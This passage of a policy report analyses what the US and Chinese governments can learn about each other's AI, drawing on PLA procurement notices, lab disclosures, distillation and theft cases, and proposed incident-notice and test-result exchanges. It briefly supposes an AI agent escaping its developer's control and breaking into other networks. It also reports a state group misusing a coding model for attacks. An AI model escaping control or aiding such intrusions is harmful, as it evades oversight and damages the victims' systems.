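| Finding ships and submarines | Recognition of underwater targets from sonar; models of normal ocean noise, temperature and shipping traffic |
| Space | Calculation of a satellite's orbit, detection of unusual changes in it, and prediction of what the satellite carries |
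| Influence | A searchable library for making fake video and audio, with source material in at least ten languages |
| Cyber operations | Detection of intruders and decoys to study them; tests of encryption methods, probably including one the Japanese government used until 2013 |
| Base security | In a single request, over 1,000 cameras, 250 drones and 130 pairs of translation glasses |

Many of the requests targeted American strengths. Probasco and colleagues noticed the PLA's persistent interest in tracking ships and submarines, where it considers itself behind, and in countering American satellites. They also think the PLA wants software to help its commanders make decisions, partly because it doesn't fully trust its own officers' judgement. Chinese generals would be unlikely to admit that distrust in a declaration to a rival.

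The PLA published these requests because it needed new suppliers. China's big state defence companies have struggled with AI, and commercial companies can't bid for work they don't know about. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of only three to six months for the winner, which suggests that units were experimenting and expected some projects to fail. Some units asked for chips designed by Nvidia or AMD, which matters to the US officials who design chip export controls.

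### The limits of the CSET study

The study used only public documents, so it covers no classified projects. Probasco and colleagues also found no requests for major weapons systems. A PLA unit with a highly sensitive project has good reason to give it quietly to a company it trusts. The sample therefore likely overrepresents cheap, experimental and less secret work, though nobody outside the PLA can tell by how much.

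Some of the documents were also ambiguous. In requests about space, the Chinese word for "target" can mean an object to observe as well as one to attack, and "algorithm" may mean AI or ordinary orbital mechanics. The researchers generally included such cases, and they assumed that requests about the ocean had a military or security purpose because the PLA had made them. This assumption is sensible, but it makes the PLA's interest in military AI look somewhat larger than a stricter reading would. They chose not to count requests by type, so the study can't show whether the PLA wanted sonar software more than fake videos.

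A bigger difficulty is that a request shows only what someone wanted. The study has no information about whether the winning companies delivered, how well their products worked or whether any unit adopted them. If the PLA ordered 100 experimental systems, it could gain 10 new capabilities or 60, depending on how many ended up in regular use, and the requests would be the same in both cases.

Other researchers can't easily check the work. The documents are no longer online, and the study doesn't cite them individually, partly because they are sensitive. CSET invites readers with questions to get in touch.

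### Chinese commercial models in the PLA

More recent notices name the models the PLA wants to use. Two committees of the US House of Representatives collected some of these notices for their report of 20 November 2026, during an investigation that was mainly about American companies that use Chinese models. The House Select Committee on China's announcement, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), describes a seven-month inquiry into where the models come from and how developers trained them. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises the military findings.

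- In October 2024 a notice asked for Z.ai's GLM models on a military office network, where the PLA could adapt them.
- In January 2026 the PLA wanted servers for an "intelligent command information system" that could support work with DeepSeek and with Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.
- In May it sought comments on a project to write software and build agents with DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and models from MiniMax. Everything had to run on an internal network with no internet connection.
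- On 2 July it asked for DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and support clinical decisions.
- On 10 July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network where personnel practise attack and defence. The model was to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

The committees did not identify any real operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. The two chairmen, both Republicans, wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk parts of critical infrastructure, so they had a reason to emphasise military links. Still, the notices are fairly specific, and the medical one shows that some of the PLA's interest in AI is ordinary.

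These notices and the published weights are more useful together than separately. When a notice names DeepSeek, American analysts know which model to test, and by testing it they can estimate what a PLA unit could do with it on the first day. The estimate becomes less reliable after that, because the unit can train the model further on its own data and connect it to its own tools, while CAISI could test only the original.

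### How China closed some of its databases

American researchers had used Chinese procurement records for years. An earlier CSET study, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), drew on 343 AI-related contracts among more than 66,000 PLA purchasing records from 2020. The two studies used different documents and definitions, so the increase from 343 to more than 9,000 is a poor measure of the growth of Chinese military AI.

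In 2023 Beijing made such research harder, partly in reaction to American think-tank reports. CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic work, suspended foreign access to some dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks that April. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that foreigners had also lost access to some company-registration records, patents and procurement documents.

Despite the restrictions, CSET collected thousands of requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and the House committees had notices from as late as July 2026. The PLA seems unable to hide its needs from foreigners without also hiding them from the Chinese companies it hopes will meet them. It could send its requests only to companies it had already approved, but then it would hear less from the newcomers it is trying to reach.

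Foreign researchers can't count on any of this staying available, though. The CSET documents disappeared from the web after someone had copied them, and an analyst starting today can't recover any that nobody copied. A treaty would at least oblige China to keep supplying what it had agreed to.

### Whether Chinese military AI is opaque

Public Chinese procurement notices show that the PLA wants to use AI to find submarines, that it was trying to procure DeepSeek in July, and roughly how long it gives contractors to deliver. Chinese military AI is therefore not entirely opaque, although Washington often describes it that way. Outsiders do understand it less well than China's civilian AI, according to Probasco and colleagues.

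China's plans for military AI are partly public, but the finished systems and their results are hard to find. No public source shows how often the PLA's sonar software mistakes a whale for a submarine, or whether commanders follow the advice of the software they ordered. The Soviet case was almost the reverse, because satellites let American analysts count missiles already in place while Soviet plans stayed mostly hidden.

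Washington would therefore learn less from a Chinese declaration of its AI projects than from one that listed which systems were in service, what they were allowed to do and how well they had performed in tests. But China would have much more reason to refuse the second kind, and the United States would find it harder to check.

### What American intelligence agencies may know

All of this evidence is public. The US government also has other sources, and a few traces of them have appeared in public. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese developers of large-scale *distillation*, training one model on another's answers. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agencies listed the American models each company had targeted since late 2024. The American developers could have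 supplied much of the evidence from their own records of questions sent to their models, so the accusation is only limited evidence of what American spying can uncover.

According to IANS, an annex to the House report describes several visits to Zhipu's Beijing headquarters by people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force, most recently in August. The committees understood the bureau's work to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. Tenders would not reveal such visits. The information may have come from an intelligence agency, though commercial phone-location data can sometimes reveal similar activity.

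Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the committees drew on classified briefings as well as hearings and agency advisories. The House Homeland Security Committee also lists a classified annex in the report's table of contents. Outsiders can't tell whether the annex describes PLA systems in detail or adds a few more visits to the list.

Any public estimate of what disclosure would be worth to Washington is therefore incomplete. In terms of the launcher example, someone who knows only the open sources might be right 60% of the time about whether a particular PLA system works, so an honest Chinese answer would remove a 40% chance of error. An American negotiator with access to secret reports might be right 90% of the time, so the same answer would remove only a 10% chance of error. But the secret reports could also be thin or wrong, as American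 estimates of stored Soviet missiles were for years, and then the negotiator would have nearly as much to learn as everyone else.

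## What China can already see of American AI

China already knows a great deal about American AI without satellites, spies or an agreement, as one would expect if open societies give most of their information away. But its knowledge is uneven. American developers publish a lot about how their models behave and which safety rules they intend to follow, but the leading ones withhold most of what a rival would need to build an equivalent model. Chinese companies are now more open in one important respect, because they release the weights of many of their best models.

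### What American developers publish and withhold

When a leading American developer releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card*, a report on what the model can do, which dangers the company tested for and what the tests found. Chinese analysts can read these reports, along with the benchmark scores developers publish, some of their research and their own accounts of incidents in which their models broke the rules.

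| | What leading developers usually publish | What they usually withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | Test results, known faults, prices | Weights, training data |
| Training | Selected research, general descriptions | Code, detailed methods, length of training |
| Unreleased models | A few scores | The models themselves, most test results |

The companies' safety frameworks set out which tests they will run and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and to publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of the frameworks of twelve developers, not all of them American, and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. About 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. In their own accounts of the changes, the developers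 did not clearly identify 64% of the material ones, and did not mention 30% even vaguely. These percentages are uncertain because an AI model did the first round of coding and no other person coded the documents independently.

A Chinese analyst who read only the announcements would therefore think American safety rules were stricter than they are. Comparing the texts is easy because Zhu has put the collection online. But developers replaced nine files without changing the version number, and American documents can disappear, as the PLA's procurement requests did; Zhu could not recover three versions known to have existed.

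Developers reveal much less about how they make their models. *Research and Development*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, finds that the most capable models are now the least transparent. For several of the largest systems, developers no longer disclose the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training time.

American AI companies also use some models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that companies increasingly use such models to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. They suggest what developers should disclose about them, partly in public documents and partly in the private reports that new laws in California, New York and the European Union require. A private report to a regulator would not help Beijing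 unless someone leaked or stole it.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September the top four models on an independent index were closed and the next four were open. Open models were about four months behind on average, and the best of them are Chinese. American testers can therefore download a close competitor to their own country's best models, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, while Chinese testers can only send questions to the leading American models. Companies that release open weights still keep some information private. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with the full recipe for its training data.

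### Whether developers are becoming more secretive

The best-known measurement suggests that AI companies are disclosing less about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. From 2024 to 2025, Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history, while xAI scored 14.

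Some of the rise and fall in scores comes from changes in method. In 2024 companies submitted their own reports for the first time and earned points for information they had not previously made public. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that the 2025 edition was the first to revise the indicators. The drop from 58 to 40 therefore overstates how much companies stopped disclosing. But companies did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, reported in 2024 how much computing it had used to train its model, but did not in 2025.

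The index also provides little evidence that American developers are far more open than Chinese ones. DeepSeek and Alibaba, first covered in 2025, were in the same middle group as Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. American companies scored slightly higher than foreign ones, mainly because they disclosed more about matters such as their usage policies. The scores measure only what companies disclose, but outsiders can also study a downloadable model and learn things its developer never wrote down.

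Late in 2026, the two leading American developers started to publish some figures they had kept private. In September, Anthropic released internal measurements of how much of its AI research AI was doing, how well the company oversaw its AI agents, and how it divided up its computing power. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic explained that it released them because the world can't currently see what is happening inside AI companies.

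On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the *pretraining loss* of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with his company's figures. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "labs rarely share this kind of data".

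A Chinese technology news outlet published the details within hours, at 6:35 the next morning, Beijing time. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists the figures for three models that Anthropic had not released.

| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of a general capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, its strongest released model | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
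| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anyone who could read Chinese now knew that Anthropic had a model 6.9 points better than anything it sold. The improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 had been only 4.7 points. Soviet planners would have greatly valued the equivalent, a chart from an American manufacturer showing the performance of its unreleased missiles.

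But the chart would not have helped them build one, and these figures don't show how to train the November model. The loss can also mislead an analyst who relies on it alone. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on the capability index (137 against 149). Much of o3's ability came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks, and the pretraining loss doesn't measure the gains from that stage.

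### How outsiders misjudged Anthropic's training runs

Kaplan's article also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. California and New York use 10²⁶ as a threshold in their AI safety laws. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same correction. McCandlish accepted that the disclosure put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, which is why developers usually keep such figures secret.

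An earlier correction of this kind concerned Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Willison (2025) quotes a note that the business professor Ethan Mollick added to an article about the model. Anthropic had told Mollick after publication that the model was not in the 10²⁶ class and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

Plenty of information about Anthropic is public, but most of it concerns the whole company. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second in practice and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ calculations would take about 28 million chip-hours and cost about $56 million, less than 1% of that quarter's spending. The rest could go on experiments, other models and answering customers'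 questions. An analyst who knew Anthropic's total spending exactly could still be wrong by a factor of ten about the size of a particular run.

Kaplan's wording refers to "most" models, which could exclude the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, as a commenter noted on LessWrong under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Outsiders can't check the claim, and Anthropic benefits from looking efficient. Still, the company has asked regulators since June to lower the threshold to 10²⁵, which would cover more of its own models, so it was hardly using the figures to escape regulation.

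Chinese analysts who used the same public estimates would have made the same mistake. If they overestimated the size of the training runs behind the best American models, they would have attributed too much of the American lead to chips and too little to better methods. China may have had more accurate figures from a secret source, but no public evidence shows that it did.

### What the American military publishes

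The Pentagon's basic rules for autonomous weapons are public. A January 2023 directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also specifies which weapons senior officials must review before development and again before use.

Some of the spending is public as well. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems for the 2026 financial year. In July 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Oversight reports also describe some of the failures. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has criticised the Pentagon's guidance on buying AI and the gaps in its inventory of AI projects.

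A Chinese officer can therefore learn what the American military says its rules are, which companies it is paying and where its auditors think it is badly organised. The directive doesn't show which weapons officials have approved under it, and a budget line for a targeting program doesn't show how often the program picks the wrong target. Classified projects don't appear in the public record. Chinese military AI looks rather similar from Washington, with public plans and hidden results, although American plans come with more spending figures and more criticism.

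The American government can also withhold basic information. In the summer of 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models before their release. The framework is civilian, but it covers models that the military may also want to use. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government still had not published it. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text in August and was suing for it by early September.

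The refusal came in a letter dated 30 October and became news in early November. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), officials found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld them all. They withheld the framework itself partly under the exemption for classified national security information.

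The lawsuit forced the government to list what it was withholding. A reader in Beijing can learn from the list that the seven-page framework is titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July, and that officials had drafted an executive order on AI security by 24 May. The list doesn't reveal which models are covered or what the government does with them. Companies that take part in the reviews must know at least some of this, which makes it harder to keep secret than if only a single ministry knew.

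### How the PLA collects open material

Published documents help a rival only if it finds, translates and reads them. The PLA has been paying for help with this for years. *Private Eyes* (Haver, 2023), a study by the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, examined procurement records published between January 2019 and January 2023. It found 50 projects in which the PLA or China's defence industry sought open-source military intelligence or tools for producing it.

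A PLA ground force unit described a typical system in April 2022:

1. A program visits foreign websites automatically and copies text, pictures, PDF files, audio and video.
2. Other software cleans up the material and translates it.
3. The system moves the results to a closed local network, where staff can search them and open the originals.

The unit wanted the system to follow trends in a type of foreign weapon, whose name it had removed from the notice. Such systems replaced much tedious work. In a September 2020 notice, an organisation linked to the Academy of Military Science complained that its staff still browsed foreign websites by hand, pasted what they found into files and translated it themselves.

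In 2019 researchers at a PLA army logistics academy published a table of useful foreign sources. It lists defence bills in Congress, American military regulations, Pentagon budgets, "supervision publications" (probably oversight reports), American war colleges and CSIS, the think tank that later searched satellite pictures for signs of a Chinese nuclear test. The Academy of Military Science also appears to have used data from the British company Clarivate to look for material on AI, quantum information and hypersonic weapons.

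Private companies do much of the collecting and translating of foreign texts for the PLA. In 2019 the PLA's 311 Base, a psychological warfare unit that reportedly targets Taiwan, wanted to install a collection of translated foreign military texts on its network. It chose the Beijing company Knowfar without competitive bidding because it considered Knowfar's collection unique.

Haver judges that open sources very likely give the PLA an intelligence advantage, because Western countries are open and China is closed. The evidence that the PLA collects this material is strong, but the evidence for an advantage is weaker. As in the CSET study of Chinese military AI, the procurement notices show what units wanted to buy, but not what their analysts learned or whether commanders believed them. Recorded Future also sells intelligence products, so it has a commercial reason to stress the value of open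 sources. Haver could do the study only because the PLA had published the notices, which a fully closed country would not have done.

The 50 projects also predate today's AI models, which can translate and summarise a long English report in seconds, so the volume of material is less of an obstacle for the PLA than it was in 2020. It is still hard to work out which of the Pentagon's many announced projects will enter service, and faster translation doesn't help much with that.

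### Paid access, copying and theft

Chinese users can also use American models directly. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, but people there can use foreign accounts or buy access from resellers. Some of these users work for the state. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 organisations around the world.

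Those hackers learned first-hand how useful the model was to them, but Anthropic could see their requests, work out what they were doing and close their accounts. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers, where the model's developer could not see the requests. But a Chinese tester who wants to know whether an American model could help plan a military operation has to send the question to an American company.

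A developer can get more out of the same access through distillation, which means sending the American model a huge number of questions and training its own model to imitate the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. American agencies made a similar accusation against six developers seven months later. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't examine its account records.

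If the accusations are right, China has obtained some of the abilities of American models in a form it can run on a closed military network. It has not obtained the weights. The American models' answers also do not show how the developer trained them, so the copier has to wait for the next American release and repeat the process.

Stolen documents can reveal methods, including details of training infrastructure that system cards and benchmark scores barely cover. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While secretly working with technology companies in China, Ding had copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the infrastructure Google uses to train AI models, including its AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together.

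The verdict doesn't show that the PLA received any of it. It is also little evidence of how common such thefts are, because the public learns mainly about the thieves who get caught. If someone has copied the weights of a leading American model without leaving a trace, nobody outside Beijing would know. The record of American misses on Soviet weapons is incomplete for the same reason, since it leaves out any that were never discovered.

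### How far this makes up for weaker satellites

China's weaker national technical means (NTM) handicap it less in tracking American AI than they would in counting missiles. Satellites can mainly show data centres, and American companies announce their large ones, often with the amount of power they will use. Local planning files and utility records add more detail. These open sources make up for most of what China might miss from orbit, at least for civilian data centres. China also has hundreds of reconnaissance satellites, and PLA units have tried to buy more images abroad. In October 2020, according to Haver, one unit wanted radar images from German, Canadian and Japanese satellites.

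They don't make up for a weakness in signals interception or hacking, if China has one. An intercepted conversation between two engineers could reveal a training method that no company would publish. The United States may be better at interception and hacking, but the public evidence doesn't allow a comparison. The cases of copying and theft show that China has other ways to get the same secrets.

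In terms of the launcher example, a Chinese analyst might be right 90% of the time about where an American company is building and what safety tests it has promised, but only 60% of the time about how it trained its best unreleased model. Better satellites would hardly raise the second figure. Both percentages are invented, but published estimates of Anthropic's training runs suggest that the second could be low even for someone who reads everything.

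Chinese officials may also doubt what they read. They can check an American budget against the contracts that follow and the auditors' complaints a few years later. They can't check Anthropic's score for its November model this way, and a suspicious reader might take it for advertising or an attempt to frighten China into an agreement. To test the score, they would need access to the model, as American testers already have to GLM-5.2.

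## Which side would gain from each kind of AI disclosure

Neither government can learn everything it wants about the other's AI from outside, so both might gain by telling each other more. They began to discuss this in 2026 but have agreed on little so far.

### The dialogue agreed in September 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to new talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent told reporters that the top two AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out American export controls on chips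 and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

Within a week both governments had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, and said both sides had agreed to use that term. The Chinese announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still used "AI". More importantly, neither government explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

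China and the US held the first session within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade and finance officials therefore lead the talks, and they probably know little about the PLA's or the Pentagon's software. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments also promised to speed up separate work on military crisis communications.

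China's response was friendly but general. Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump they could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. A foreign ministry spokesman said on 28 September that China was willing to keep talking but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). China also preferred shared institutions in the test-ban negotiations of the 1990s.

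The next round was due in November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises a speech Bessent gave on the 10th. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, keep human judgement in command, and set up the direct channel. He was offering to share testing methods, which is much less than sharing the results. He also described the channel as not yet in place.

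Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also gave a weaker version, that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A ship's gun that automatically shoots down an incoming missile would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

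The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but mentions neither a military agreement nor the incident channel. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation. Over a week later, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Neither Bessent's account nor Xinhua's mentions a separate November meeting of officials. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

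### Incident notices

An incident notice is a warning to a rival that something has gone wrong, for example that an AI agent has escaped its developer's control and is breaking into other computers. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give similar notices in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon.

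American developers already publish some accounts of their models' misbehaviour, so Beijing would often learn of an incident earlier from an official notice but wouldn't learn much more about it. Washington would probably learn more from a Chinese notice. American testers can download many Chinese models, but they can't observe what those models do inside a Chinese company or on a PLA network.

A notice is most useful when the receiver might mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose Chinese engineers find an American AI agent inside the control system of a power grid, and their government thinks an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. Suppose also that Washington would send a prompt warning after 80% of accidents, but after only 10% of attacks, as a cover story. If a warning arrives, the chance that the intrusion was an accident is

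0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 89%

If no warning arrives, the chance of an accident is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or 18%. The channel therefore makes warnings reassuring and silence more alarming. A government that signs up and then delays a warning by a day, perhaps because the company responsible hasn't told it what happened, could look guiltier than it would without the channel. If Washington sent cover stories after 80% of its attacks too, Beijing would learn nothing from a warning.

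The receiver can check some notices against its own network records. It can't do this for an accident that stays inside a rival's laboratory, or know how many such accidents the rival has left out. A description of how an agent got out of one company's systems might also help an attacker get in. A first notice could leave out most of these details and identify only the agent, the networks at risk and how to stop the agent.

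Deciding what counts as an incident will be hard. Bessent wants each nation to report serious incidents "involving its models". In 2025, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code, which runs on an American model, against about 30 organisations. Under Bessent's wording, the US might have had to alert China to an operation that China was sponsoring.

A notice also has to reach the right person. In 1995 Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile attack. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Routine test messages about minor faults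 could build this habit and would show each side how long the other takes to answer.

### Computing clusters and training runs

A declaration of large computing clusters would list sites, chips and perhaps the biggest training runs. Both countries can already find most of the buildings, because American companies announce theirs, and satellites and investment documents reveal many of the Chinese ones. The main uncertainties are which chips a Chinese site contains and how an American company trained a particular model.

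China might therefore learn more from American declarations of training runs. Public estimates of the size of Anthropic's runs were too high until the company corrected them. An accurate list would help Chinese planners judge how much of the American lead comes from chips and how much from better methods. They could then decide where to spend money, although they couldn't repeat a run just from knowing its size.

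The United States would learn more than China from disclosures about chips and could act on the information sooner. Bessent told CNBC that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy with a licence. If a Chinese declaration listed better ones, American officials would know that chips had got past their export controls and might be able to trace the sellers. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. A Chinese list of computing power rented abroad would have shown the department exactly what to cut off. Beijing is unlikely to provide such a list while the talks exclude the controls.

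A declared cluster limits what a state can credibly claim about its training runs, but not by much. Suppose a site has 60,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice, for a total of 2.4 × 10¹⁹ a second. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations would take about 48 days. If the owner declares only one run of 10²⁵ for the year, that accounts for 1.3% of the site's capacity. The owner may have used the rest to answer customers' questions, or for seven undeclared runs of 10²⁶. A satellite could confirm that the site was busy all year, but that would be true in either case.

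Distinguishing them would require something inside the building, such as a meter on the power supply or records from the chips. Most of the equipment Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe for this is not ready.

### Results of dangerous-capability tests

Developers and governments test whether models can help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and whether the models evade human control. American developers publish many of the results in system cards. China publishes some tests too. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory released an assessment of more than a dozen Chinese and American models that covered several of these dangers.

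The United States doesn't have to rely on China's reports about released Chinese models, because it can test the models itself. Suppose a Chinese developer reports that its model succeeds at 20% of a set of hacking tasks. If CAISI downloads the model and gives it 100 similar tasks, chance will rarely move the result by more than about eight percentage points. A result of 45% would show that something was wrong with the Chinese figure, though the developer might have used poorer tools rather than lied. China can't do the same with the leading American models, because it would have to send its questions to the developer.

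China would therefore learn more from an exchange of results, while the United States could be surer of what it received. The United States would lose some of that certainty if Beijing used its draft export controls to keep new weights at home. Each country would also learn about the other's unreleased models, which it cannot test. Washington would get its first official figures for the models Chinese companies hold back, and Beijing would get more than the few scores American developers choose to publish.

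Most test results are more useful for defence than for attack. If hospitals and power companies know that a model can exploit a certain type of software flaw, they can fix the flaw before criminals get a comparable model. The test questions and successful answers are far more dangerous to share. A biological test might include the instructions that its designers hope nobody will get from the model. The two sides could exchange only scores, the number of tasks and a general description of each test.

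Bessent's "best practices" are even less sensitive, but sharing them could still be awkward for Washington. An American nonprofit is suing to read the unpublished US framework for reviewing new models. If American officials explained that framework to their Chinese counterparts, Beijing would know more about it than the nonprofit does.

### Rules and testing for military AI

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans must maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had said so together. They also agreed to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner".

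Beijing learned little about American policy from the statement, because the Pentagon had already promised publicly in 2022 to keep a human involved in nuclear decisions. Washington got a commitment that China had not made so explicitly before. Neither side gave up a secret, which helps explain why they could agree, but neither can check that the other is complying. The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but doesn't mention the software that warns the decision-maker of an attack.

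Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding extends the principle to conventional forces, where it is even harder to interpret. Suppose software recommends 120 targets an hour to one officer, who must approve each strike and so has 30 seconds per target. A careful review and an automatic click on "approve" would look identical from a foreign satellite, and both governments could truthfully say that a human was involved.

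It would help if both sides disclosed more detailed rules on autonomous weapons, such as who approves them and when operators must be able to stop them. The United States would learn more from this, because the Pentagon's directive on these weapons is public and China has published no comparable rulebook. China could still ask useful questions, such as which weapons officials have approved under the directive. Information of this kind gives an attacker little help.

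Test results are different because they can show a rival how to defeat a system. Suppose an exchange reveals that one side's targeting program recognises 95% of missile launchers in the open but only 40% of those under wet camouflage netting. The other side would immediately order more netting. Both sides would learn a great deal from the exchange, but the more honestly each reported its failures, the more easily the other could exploit them. Chinese officers who fear that disclosure exposes the weaker side would therefore have a good case for withholding such figures, and so would the Pentagon.

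Some rules can be checked by watching what forces do. If each navy tells the other how its unmanned boats will behave when a foreign warship approaches, crews can compare the promise with what happens at sea. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for encounters between their manned ships and aircraft, and neither had to let the other inspect its equipment. Vaynman and Volpe similarly suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what they possess. This would work for unmanned boats, but not for a program that advises a general in a bunker, because a rival couldn't see how it was used.

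### Model weights and training methods

An exchange of weights would be the most unequal of the five. Anyone can already download many of the best Chinese models, so Beijing would hand over much that Washington already had. The leading American developers keep their weights secret, so China would gain models it could run on closed military networks, without paying the developers or letting them see its questions. It could also remove the safeguards. China could easily check that the weights were genuine by running the model and comparing its answers with those of the public service.

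The exchange would be less lopsided if it covered only unreleased models or military versions of released ones. The United States doesn't have the weights of models that PLA units have trained further on their own data. But a state that handed over such weights would give its rival a working weapon and a way to study that weapon's faults.

Training methods are harder to assess because companies in both countries withhold important details. American developers seem to have more to lose because their best models are still ahead. A method is also hard to take back once a rival has read it. The receiver can try the method but can only partly check it, since a failure may mean that the description was false or that the receiver's own engineers made a mistake. Bessent did not suggest exchanging weights or methods in his November speech.

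A narrower alternative is supervised access. Chinese testers could run agreed questions on an American model while the weights stayed on American computers, and the developer could promise not to study the questions. Beijing could then check American test results, which it cannot do now, but it would still have to trust that it was testing the right model.

### The five kinds compared

The ratings below are an overall judgement from the evidence, not the findings of any published study. Military AI has two rows because its rules and its test results differ so much.

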